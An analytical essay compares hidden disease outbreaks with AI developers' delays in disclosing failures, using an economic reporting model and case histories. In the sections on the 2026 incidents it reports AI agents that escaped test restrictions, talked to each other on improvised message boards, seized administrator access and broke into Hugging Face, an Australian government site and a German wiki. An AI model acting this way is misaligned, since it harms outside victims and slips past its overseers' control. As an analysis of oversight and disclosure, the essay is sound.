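# Where the comparison between hidden disease outbreaks and hidden AI failures breaks down

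## How hiding an outbreak compares with hiding an AI failure

Countries that find an outbreak of infectious disease have a duty to tell the rest of the world. From 1951, international regulations required members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to notify it of cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. WHO had no power to enforce the rule, and *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) describes governments that broke it because they feared what other countries would do to their trade and travel. An outbreak is easiest to stop while it is small, and that chance is lost when a government keeps quiet for weeks, as China did with SARS in the winter of 2002–03.

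Some people expect AI *developers*, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable of their time), to behave in the same way. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer or user did not intend and would not accept. Much of the concern is about *agents*, AI models that carry out a task over many steps with access to tools or computer systems. For example, an agent that has to get a program running might log in with a password that nobody gave it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists attempting unauthorised actions and acquiring unexpected resources among the early signs of misalignment. It recommends a low threshold for recording these signs, so that warnings surface before anyone has confirmed misalignment.

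A *window* is the period in which signs of a hazard exist and people can still reverse its course. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels that help show when one opens. At Level 0, nobody has observed any signs. Signs appear only in research or controlled tests at Level 1, in isolated cases of real use at Level 2, and in a consistent pattern across deployments at Level 3. At Level 4, they are widespread and people have suffered measurable harm. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put a group of AI incidents from 2026 at Level 2. A window opens somewhere around Level 1 and closes when nobody can undo what has happened. To *waste* a window is to let it pass without taking the action that the available signs justified.

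### The argument and its premises

The comparison with disease is already in use: *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for instance, proposes that authorities declare phases for AI incidents instead of merely collecting them in a database. The gloomier use of it is an argument by analogy, which runs like this:

1. One party learns of the hazard before anyone else does.
2. Reporting the hazard costs that party dearly.
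3. Its silence harms others.
4. The hazard grows in the meantime.
5. So parties in this position will waste windows.

In an outbreak, a health ministry has the laboratory results first, other countries respond to a report with trade bans, and infections multiply and cross borders while the ministry hesitates. AI failures fit this pattern less closely. A developer's staff can read the records of what an agent did inside the lab, while outsiders, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), see mainly the misbehaviour that developers choose to publish. A developer that reports a failure could lose customers or face an investigation, and much of the harm from silence would fall on people outside the company. The least settled point is whether the hazard grows as an outbreak does. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats the spread of misalignment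 after a model goes into use as a separate risk, and notes that, with one exception, AI companies had not explicitly discussed it for particular models.

What a developer gains or loses by reporting a failure still matters, even where the law requires a report. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Countries had a 24-hour rule for reporting outbreaks too, but such a rule doesn't guarantee compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggests that reporting systems may work better when the reporters have an interest in the result.

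Most differences between bacteria and software don't matter here because they don't change a premise behind the conclusion. Cholera travels in water and an AI agent acts through computer networks, but the argument does not depend on the route. It does depend on the hazard growing while the developer stays silent, and that would not have to happen if the developer could switch off a faulty model on the day it noticed the fault. The history of outbreaks would then give no reason to expect developers to misuse the time before disclosure, though that would not prove they will use it well.

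The argument also has a gap unrelated to AI. Its premises include the disadvantages of reporting but not the benefits. A country that reports an outbreak may get help stopping an epidemic that would kill its own people. Whether it stays silent depends on whether the disadvantages outweigh the benefits, so the argument needs a way to compare them.

### The reporting rule

Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, provide one. Theirs is a game with three players: a country that may suffer an outbreak, its trading partners, and WHO. The country decides how much to spend on looking for disease. If a test comes back positive, it decides whether to report. After a report, WHO sends medical help and the trading partners impose sanctions, both at once, and then the outbreak either becomes an epidemic or dies down. (The published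 version, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), keeps the same basic conflict; the formulas below follow the 2007 draft, with simpler symbols.)

A country with a positive test has already paid for the test. That expense is the same whatever the country does next, so it doesn't affect the comparison between its options.

Start with the simplest case, in which the test gives no false alarms and trading partners act only on a report. If the country stays silent, the outbreak becomes an epidemic with probability p₀ and costs the country L, so its expected loss is p₀ × L. If it reports, outside help lowers the probability to p₁, but sanctions cost it S, the penalty for reporting. Its expected loss is then p₁ × L + S. Reporting is the better course when

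S ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × L

Now let the outsiders have suspicions. Trading partners know that tests miss some outbreaks, so they may cut back trade with a country that has reported nothing. Poultry sales in Bulgaria fell by 60 percent in 2006 before anyone had found bird flu in the country's swans. Call this the penalty on suspicion, R. A silent country pays R and a reporting country pays S, so the real price of reporting is the difference between them:

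S − R ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × L

The last step allows for false alarms. Let v be the *predictive value* of the test, the probability that the outbreak is real given that the test came up positive. Help can avert an epidemic only if there is an outbreak to contain, while the sanctions follow the report in either case. The expected gain therefore shrinks in proportion to v, and the penalties stay as they were:

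S − R ≤ v × (p₀ − p₁) × L

Under the reporting rule, a country reports if the net penalty is no larger than the product of the predictive value, the amount by which outside help reduces the chance of an epidemic, and the country's own loss. Some invented numbers, in arbitrary units, illustrate the rule.

| Quantity | Symbol | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's own loss in an epidemic | L | 1,000 |
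| Worldwide loss, including the reporter's | – | 10,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic without outside help | p₀ | 0.5 |
| Chance of an epidemic with outside help | p₁ | 0.2 |
| Penalty for reporting | S | 250 |
| Penalty on suspicion | R | 50 |
| Predictive value | v | 1 |

If the country keeps silent, it expects to lose 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 from the epidemic and 50 from suspicion, a total of 550. If it reports, it expects to lose 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 from the epidemic and 250 from sanctions, a total of 450. The gain from help (300) exceeds the net penalty (200), so by the rule the country reports, and it expects to lose 100 less than if it kept silent.

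All four premises of the analogy are true of this country. It knows first, reporting costs it a quarter of what a full epidemic would, others would bear nine tenths of the damage, and the danger grows if it waits. Yet it still reports the outbreak. The conclusion that it will hide the outbreak follows only if the net penalty for reporting exceeds what the country stands to save by reporting, so "dearly" in the second premise has to mean at least that much.

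Raise S from 250 to 400 and that happens. The net penalty is now 350 against a gain of 300, and silence saves the country 50. The worldwide loss of 10,000 appears nowhere in the rule. Outside help would have cut the expected worldwide loss from 5,000 to 2,000, and only 300 of that 3,000 belongs to the country making the decision. To spare itself 50, it leaves the rest of the world 2,700 worse off in expectation. (This ignores the fact that trade bans also slow the spread of disease, which Malani and Laxminarayan do count.)

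A less obvious result of their model is that sanctions based on suspicion can encourage reporting. If S stays at 400 but R rises from 50 to 150, the net penalty drops to 250 and the country reports again. Sanctions against countries that have admitted nothing look unfair, but they reduce the added penalty for reporting, so Malani and Laxminarayan advise against limiting them. The margin between gain and net penalty also determines how hard a country looks for disease. In their model, a country that would not report a positive test has no reason to pay for the test.

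Nobody promises the country a small penalty for reporting an outbreak because the promise would not be credible. Once the country reports, each trading partner protects itself and ignores the country's losses, and WHO gives whatever help it judges worthwhile, regardless of what it may have threatened or promised beforehand. WHO and the trading partners cannot coordinate, and because the trading partners are a scattered group, they can only refuse to trade.

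Malani and Laxminarayan saw the same structure in cases outside medicine, including schools that must report student violence, cities that must report crime, and companies that must detect product defects and report them to the government and to consumers or investors. An AI developer with a misaligned model appears similar to a company with a defective product. However, Malani and Laxminarayan's model may not fully fit even ordinary companies. It assumes that nobody punishes a country after a full epidemic, since the country has suffered enough already, but companies cannot count on being spared. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) notes that food producers sometimes issue warnings or withdraw products to protect themselves from legal action by consumers. The prospect of a later penalty for staying silent encourages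 reporting, and the rule does not include this penalty.

A difference between outbreaks and AI failures matters here only if it changes a term in the rule. A developer's control over its own models affects p₀ − p₁, the part of the danger that only outside help removes. The clarity of the evidence affects v. What outsiders can see of a lab affects R, and what rivals gain from a disclosure affects S, since a customer who leaves one developer may well go to another. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, the closest counterpart for AI, describes two competing labs that each receive private warnings and decide whether to share their evidence with each other.

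### Do penalties change what countries report?

The rule is theoretical, and two of the three researchers who later tested it had also developed it. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tested it using the reports of meningococcal meningitis that 54 African countries sent to WHO between 1966 and 2002. Two events in those years each changed a different side of the rule.

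After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated against the disease. Saudi officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where meningitis was endemic, many of whom could not afford the $55 vaccine. A government that reported meningitis therefore risked making the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens, which raised S. After a large epidemic south of the Sahara in 1996, WHO set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine only to countries that could show their case numbers had crossed an epidemic threshold, so reporting an outbreak now brought more help than before.

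For each country and year, Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether the country had reported any cases, then calculated the change from the previous year. They compared these changes across three periods (before the Saudi rule, between the rule and the vaccine scheme, and after the scheme began), excluded the transition years 1988 and 1996, and accounted for fixed differences between countries. The control was measles, which neither policy affected, so a general decline or improvement in record-keeping should have appeared in the reports of both diseases.

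Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5.0 percent of the countries, or between two and three, stopped reporting meningitis each year relative to the earlier trend. The trend reversed under the vaccine scheme, and 6.2 percent more countries reported each year. The trend in measles reporting did not change significantly at either point.

The countries whose reporting fell were mostly outside the meningitis belt, the 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country inside the belt could not have convincingly claimed to be free of the disease. We would expect this pattern if suspicion has the effect that the rule assigns to R, although they did not measure suspicion.

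The study's measles data begin in 1980, so its regressions cover only 1980 to 2002, and the earlier years serve mainly to sort countries by how much meningitis they used to have. When the estimate directly includes the comparison with measles, the effect of the Saudi rule falls to 3.4 percent a year and is significant only at the 10 percent level, while the effect of the vaccine scheme persists at 6.6 percent. WHO introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis at the same time as the vaccine scheme, and that change alone could have raised the number of reported cases. Laxminarayan and colleagues answer that a better method should have helped the belt countries most, but the rise was larger outside the belt.

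Nobody knows how many outbreaks there were, so a year without a report may have been a year without meningitis. The researchers reply that if vaccination had reduced the disease, reports should also have dropped in the worst-affected countries, but the drop there was much smaller. These answers are reasonable, but the study is observational, and the researchers warn that it cannot prove causation. It provides better evidence that help encourages reporting than that penalties discourage it, while the argument about AI developers relies on the effect of penalties.

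Outbreaks also go unreported for more mundane reasons than fear of penalties. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists who worked in 19 countries and territories. More respondents rated lack of staff as a high-impact barrier than any other (28 of 56). Worries about economic damage and reputation also came up, both in the survey and in 16 follow-up interviews. The respondents were volunteers, and many worked below the national level, where they may never see a ministry decide to withhold a result. Still, many missing reports are not the result of a calculated decision.

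Some motives for silence are not economic. The National Research Council mentions officials who fear for their careers. It also mentions Cuba's suppression of news about dengue fever in the late 1990s, which was embarrassing for a country whose mosquito control had won high praise. These motives belong in S as much as lost exports do, though they are harder to count.

### Peru's cholera report of 1991

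Writers on this subject often cite Peru to show how large the penalty for reporting an outbreak can be. On 29 January 1991 the health ministry learned of a rise in gastroenteritis in Chancay, on the coast north of Lima, and a field team identified cholera. By 9 February, according to Cash and Narasimhan, 1,859 people had needed hospital treatment and 66 had died. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable food from Peru. Argentina banned Peruvian fish products and suspended a football match, and the European Community boycotted Peruvian fish within two weeks. In April, WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control pointed out that nobody had ever documented a cholera outbreak caused by food imported across a border.

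Private buyers went further than governments. *Cholera Compounds Peru's Economic Misery* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that foreigners had cancelled about half of their bookings, and that some importers avoided Peruvian goods that were legal to import. Others would take them only if the label did not mention Peru.

Cash and Narasimhan put Peru's 1991 trade losses at more than $770 million and its tourism losses at $150 million. Malani and Laxminarayan estimate that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism together, which they say far exceeded the epidemic's losses in health and productivity. Peru's exports were then a little over $3 billion a year, so the losses were very large on either estimate.

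Peru's export losses from the 1991 cholera epidemic were probably much smaller than first estimated. Early estimates ran from $350 million to about $1 billion, often with no stated method. Suárez and Bradford (1993) re-examined them for the US Agency for International Development in *The Economic Impact of the Cholera Epidemic in Peru*. Most of the import bans were short or narrow. By 19 March the European Community had agreed to block only goods without an official certificate of quality, and two days later the Andean countries lifted their restrictions on one another's exports. Sales of fishmeal, the largest export thought to be at risk, rose substantially that year. The only sizeable export losses were perishable goods in transit during the first weeks, worth $8.1 million.

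Tourism earnings fell by about $77 million, but Suárez and Bradford attributed most of the drop to terrorism and a decline in the industry's competitiveness, and only a fifth of it, $15.4 million, to cholera. They also counted $26.9 million for fish and street food that Peruvians stopped buying, which brought their total to $50.4 million, about a fifteenth of the $770 million. The $150 million for tourism may have been a forecast rather than a measurement, since it matches one that the president of Peru's tourism chamber gave the Los Angeles Times in April 1991.

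The revised figures are rough too. Suárez and Bradford worked from secondary data and called their results preliminary, and the one-fifth share of the fall in tourism attributed to cholera is an assumption. Another economist, Petrera, had attributed close to 80 percent of that fall to cholera, or $84.8 million, which would bring the total penalty to about $120 million. Suárez and Bradford estimated that the illness itself cost Peru $125.9 million in 1991 in treatment, lost work and early deaths. The low estimate of the penalty therefore contradicts the claim that it dwarfed the damage from the disease, and the high estimate doesn't support it.

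Peru reported the outbreak anyway. The National Research Council, which misdates the episode to the late 1990s, cites it as an example of a country maintaining its reputation for reliability. The rule suggests another explanation: an outbreak with thousands of patients could not have stayed secret for long, so hiding it would soon have harmed Peru nearly as much as reporting it.

For other governments, the actual loss may matter less than what they believe it was. The S in the rule is the loss a government expects when it decides, and in the spring of 1991 forecasts went up to a billion dollars. Suárez and Bradford put the damage at about $50 million in 1993, but in 2000 a health minister could still read the figure of $770 million in WHO's own bulletin.

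## Concealing, delaying and failing to notice

A health minister who believes that figure has a reason to hide an outbreak, but only after somebody has found one. Similarly, fear of a penalty can explain an AI company's silence about something its model has done only if the company knows about it. Whether the AI incidents of 2026 resemble hidden outbreaks therefore depends on what the developers knew and when.

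### Four ways to waste a window

- *Concealment*: people know of the hazard and withhold it from those who could act on it, as Cuba did with dengue fever.
- *Delay after discovery*: they know of the hazard and mean to report it, but wait for more facts or for someone's approval.
- *Failing to notice*: the signs exist, but nobody reads them or grasps what they mean. A health ministry without enough staff can miss an outbreak this way.
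- *Choosing not to look*: they could check at a reasonable cost, but would rather not know.

The people at risk lose the same time in all four cases. The comparison with disease is still about concealment, because it rests on the claim that a penalty for reporting leads countries to decide to stay silent. A country without a positive test has no such decision to make and would be silent even without a penalty. A country that delays has already decided to report, so the penalty may have slowed the report but didn't prevent it. Choosing not to look is harder to classify, because a penalty for reporting can also discourage testing.

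The remedies also differ. A smaller penalty for reporting makes concealment less attractive, and a legal deadline shortens delay. Neither helps when people fail to notice a problem, because they can't report what they haven't found.

Outsiders will struggle to tell concealment from delay, since in both cases the company knows about the failure and they don't. To help distinguish the two, they can consider what the company did while it waited and whether it disclosed the failure before someone else forced it to.

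The time between the first sign of a failure and the first report of it has up to three parts. At first, nobody at the company has noticed the sign. Then someone has noticed it, but the company doesn't understand what it means. Finally, the company understands but hasn't yet told anyone who could act, and this is the only part that can include concealment.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access for the test, ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a technical report.

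On 12 May, an agent in an earlier training run left a note asking other agents for a file. Others found the note and began to leave their own, although OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had knocked out an internal system by overloading it. The responders found that agents had obtained administrator access, so they took the system offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July.

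By the next day, agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that identified the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

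The public announcement came 70 days after the first note. If "late May" means 26 May, when agents first reached the internet, the signs went unnoticed for 14 days. For the next 55 days, people at OpenAI had seen signs but the company had not connected them to an attack on anyone. One day passed between the attribution and the announcement. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) says that OpenAI "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's disclosure to confirm the incident. The five days are right, but for four of them OpenAI apparently did not know it had anything to confirm. If it had known, its enquiry of 17 July would have been odd.

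This count favors OpenAI, however, because it takes "understood" to mean "understood that our agents attacked Hugging Face". A company can understand a hazard before it harms anyone. By 27 June, the responders knew that agents in a cybersecurity test were communicating without permission and probing the internal network. If that counts as understanding, the period in which OpenAI understood the problem but had not disclosed it grows from one day to 24, and the period in which it had noticed but not understood shrinks to 32 days. During those 24 days, on 6 July, OpenAI reported the software flaw that the agents had used to the maker of the software. But as far as its own account shows, it did not tell anyone outside the company that its agents had found and used the flaw unprompted.

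OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or see its significance. The late-May team and the June responders did know about it, so the failure was in how information passed between groups and in a poor judgement on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing warning signs and failing to act on them, and both descriptions fit. OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote only "could have" in the technical report.

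Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. The company invited two outside groups, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, to study the incident. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the late-May sighting, the decision of 27 June or the attribution, the events that would show who knew what.

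### The Medicare statistics portal

While the message board was running, another OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It couldn't get the figures by ordinary means, so it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the break-in to 18 June, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). In Australia it was already the early morning of 19 June. The agent obtained internal files and unpublished statistics, but as far as OpenAI and the government could tell, it didn't obtain anyone's medical records.

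Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for almost eight weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching records of its earlier training and testing for other victims, and its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives that date in a timeline drawn from government documents tabled in parliament. The date is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the search found the Australian incidents in mid-August.

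OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

The email came 83 days after the break-in, by Australian dates. The break-in went unnoticed for the first 54 days. The other 29 are the most awkward part of the record for OpenAI, because its security team had written the incident down but the people who could fix the website didn't know about it. Anyone else who found the same flaw during that time could have used it.

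OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the same reason to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney a week later. He added that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

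The explanation is plausible but has two weak points. The first is that the wait did not produce a full account. OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its statement of 29 September, which *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces at length, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. After a month of investigation the company was still sending preliminary findings, which it could have done in August.

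The other weak point is that in July OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, and labelled the findings preliminary. Hugging Face had already gone public by then and was hunting for the attacker, while nobody in Australia suspected anything in August. In the terms of the reporting rule, the penalty on suspicion was high in July and close to zero in August. OpenAI was quick to report in July and slow in August, as one would expect under the rule from a reporter that responds to penalties. But two incidents can't establish a pattern, and there is a more innocent reading. In August OpenAI was working through a long list of possible victims, and a health statistics website may not have seemed urgent.

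Still, nobody forced OpenAI to end the delay. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. A company set on concealment would not have sent it. "Delay after discovery" is therefore the better description, though the company was under no outside pressure to hurry.

Faster reporting by OpenAI would have saved less time than the anger in Canberra might suggest. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Dave Orr, head of safeguards at the rival developer Anthropic, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". If OpenAI had notified the agency three days after discovering the break-in, the agency would have heard 26 days sooner, but still 57 days after the break-in happened. California's deadline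 of 15 days from discovery would have saved 14 days.

### Anthropic's search and the German wiki

In July Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, which it did not name. *Deviant Machines* counts four such incidents. All of them took place in cybersecurity exercises in which the models had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. In one, a model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 computers.

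Anthropic appears to have searched for incidents, announced the three it found, and missed a fourth. A developer can therefore miss a failure in its own records even while searching for failures. Orr told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, but the missed incident is a reason to treat that answer as provisional.

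In the autumn OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, dating as far back as November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents. Few dates for these incidents have been published, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from concealment, slow disclosure or failure to notice. But OpenAI needed its own AI models to find out whom its agents had affected, so it can't have known about most of the incidents from the start.

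One incident fits concealment better. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI then denied that its lawyers had put pressure on employees, though the employees' allegation was about executives. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company also acknowledged that such incidents called for more openness.

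If the employees are right, this was concealment: people at the company knew about the problem, people who could have acted did not, and it became public because a journalist reported it. The testimony is anonymous, and Fortune described the other evidence that OpenAI knew as strong but circumstantial. Even so, the case shows that AI developers' silence is not always a failure to notice. It also happened in the same months as OpenAI's Medicare delay, which makes the company's innocent explanation of that delay somewhat harder to accept.

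### What officials knew about SARS

The first known patient with SARS, a severe and often fatal pneumonia, fell ill in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002. For about seven weeks the cases looked like scattered, unexplained pneumonia. In early January 2003 the province sent experts to investigate a cluster in which hospital staff had caught the disease, and on 27 January the provincial health bureau received a report on the outbreak marked top secret. Under Chinese rules at the time, an infectious disease outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it.

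Guangdong officials first publicly reported the outbreak on 11 February, with about 300 cases and five deaths, and said that it was under control. Ten days later an infected doctor from the province checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. On 3 April the health minister told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that one military hospital in the city had 60. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed both the minister and the city's mayor. By the time the epidemic ended in July, about 8,100 people had caught SARS and 774 had died.

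Chinese officials did not fully understand the outbreak they were hiding. Scientists identified the virus only in the spring, and some of the early confusion was genuine. But from late January the authorities knew that a contagious pneumonia was spreading through hospitals, which was enough for other hospitals and other countries to act on. Their silence broke no WHO regulation, because the duty to notify did not cover SARS. It was still concealment, and in April they went further and gave a false count.

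### How much of the delay was concealment

The table gives the delays in days. It lists each of OpenAI's two incidents twice, once under the interpretation that favours the company and once under the one that doesn't.

| Incident | Unnoticed | Noticed, not understood | Understood, untold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, if OpenAI understood on 20 July | 14 | 55 | 1 | 70 |
| Hugging Face, if OpenAI understood on 27 June | 14 | 32 | 24 | 70 |
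| Medicare, if OpenAI needed the time to investigate | 54 | 29 | 0 | 83 |
| Medicare, if it knew enough on 12 August | 54 | 0 | 29 | 83 |
| SARS, 16 November to 20 April | 47 | 25 | 83 | 155 |

OpenAI understood the problem without disclosing it for 53 of the 153 days, or 35 percent, on the harshest reading, and for one day on the most generous. The share for SARS is 54 percent, but it falls to 17 percent (15 of 87 days) if we count the silence as ending with the announcement of 11 February. The longer count is fairer because officials kept understating the outbreak for weeks after that announcement, but these percentages depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

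The claim that most of the AI delay was not concealment therefore holds for these two incidents, even if every day that a developer knew and didn't tell counts as concealment. It may not hold for AI developers in general. *Deviant Machines* cautions that the record is "selected by disclosure", so an incident that a developer hid successfully isn't in it. The German wiki incident nearly stayed out of the record too. The dates do show that a developer can waste a window of two or three months with little or no concealment.

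The 54 percent also doesn't reflect the different effects of the delays. Chinese officials withheld the news while the disease was spreading from person to person, and each week of delay added cases. The Medicare agent had finished its work in June, so the 29 days left a flaw open but did not make the intrusion any larger. The Hugging Face window was more harmful than the Medicare delay, because a response to the signs in late May or June might have prevented the attack in July. Almost none of that window was lost because someone decided to keep quiet about an attack.

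### Whether weak monitoring is a choice

One reply is that a developer is responsible for what it fails to see. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious behaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It improved that version with hindsight, so the one it had in July might have done worse. But OpenAI decided where to run the software, and in that sense the 14 and 54 unnoticed days were the result of a choice.

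OpenAI's stated reason for running the tests with reduced safeguards doesn't fully answer the reply. The company wanted to measure what the models could do at their best, and a filter that blocks dangerous actions would have distorted the results. But a monitor that only reads the records and raises an alarm wouldn't have to change the score.

The comparison with disease holds only if a developer chose weak monitoring because of the penalty for reporting. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, a ministry stops testing because it gains nothing from a result it would hide. A developer can act on a result without telling anyone, by stopping the run or repairing the system, so monitoring is useful even to a company that plans to keep quiet. OpenAI had particular reason to want it, because its own systems were among the targets, and on 19 July agents gained administrator control of one of its computing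 clusters. Cost, haste and a poor guess about where the danger lay explain the weak monitoring at least as well as the penalty does, and a smaller penalty would have corrected none of them.

After July, OpenAI spent half a million dollars a day on searching, which also suggests that it had not been avoiding the problem, since companies that prefer not to know don't usually spend that much to find out. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attack was public by then and OpenAI would have had trouble justifying a refusal to search. What its managers said before July, when they decided which tests to monitor, would be better evidence than anything the company has done since, but nobody has published it.

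The reply will become stronger with time. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all training and testing that gives tools to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Since August, other developers have been able to read what unmonitored tests can lead to and what sort of monitoring might have caught it. Reporting deadlines that start on discovery also give them a new reason to discover less, because they don't have to report what they haven't found. A developer that still leaves such tests unmonitored will find it harder to say that it merely failed to notice.

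## Whether the developer controls the hazard

A developer that has noticed a failure seems to have an advantage over a health ministry. The argument is that a company can switch off its own model, while a virus spreads whatever the government does. If that is right, the hazard need not grow while the developer keeps quiet, and one premise of the comparison with disease does not hold.

"Control" here can mean stopping the hazard from growing, recalling what has already got out (such as infected travellers or copies of a model), or preventing the same failure from arising somewhere else. A government or a company can have one of these abilities without the others, and an off switch can only stop growth.

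### How health workers stopped SARS

SARS is a standard example of a hidden outbreak, but it was brought under control even though nobody had a vaccine or an antiviral drug. On 5 July 2003, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) announced the end of the last known chain of person-to-person transmission. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* gives most of the credit to traditional measures: finding and isolating patients, quarantining their close contacts, and tightening infection control in hospitals and homes.

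These measures worked because people with SARS apparently were not infectious before they had symptoms. According to *Evaluation of Border Entry Screening for Infectious Diseases in Humans*, the amount of virus in their blood peaked about ten days after symptoms began. A hospital that isolated a patient promptly could therefore prevent most of the infections the patient would have caused. Influenza is harder to contain this way because, as *Avian Influenza* points out, people pass it on before they know they are ill.

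The spread of SARS in the winter of 2002–03 depended on what China did. *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics* says that hospitals did not isolate patients or their contacts at first, and that the country missed its best opportunity to contain the disease. Silence about the outbreak was part of the reason, because hospital staff who have never heard of a new pneumonia have no reason to take special precautions against it. The claim about pathogens is therefore too strong, at least for a disease that shows signs before it spreads.

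### Outbreaks from a country's own laboratories

Some governments have had even more control over the source of an outbreak because the pathogen escaped from a laboratory in their own country. If such control made hiding an outbreak harmless, these cases should be the least worrying.

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Nine in ten of those they could place had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at a military microbiology facility. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along that line. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and hardly ever during the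 rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it.

The military could stop any further release by fitting a filter, and human anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the hazard could not multiply. The authorities still concealed the release. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, and contaminated meat remained the official explanation until the early 1990s. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, as saying that military work had caused the outbreak.

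At least 66 people died, and an early warning might have saved some of them. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, but laboratories did not confirm anthrax until 11 April. Officials then gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. People were still falling ill in the middle of May. If the facility had warned the city's doctors on 2 April, they could have treated people downwind before anyone had symptoms. The facility may not have been able to give that warning, because officials there later said they knew of no escape of anthrax.

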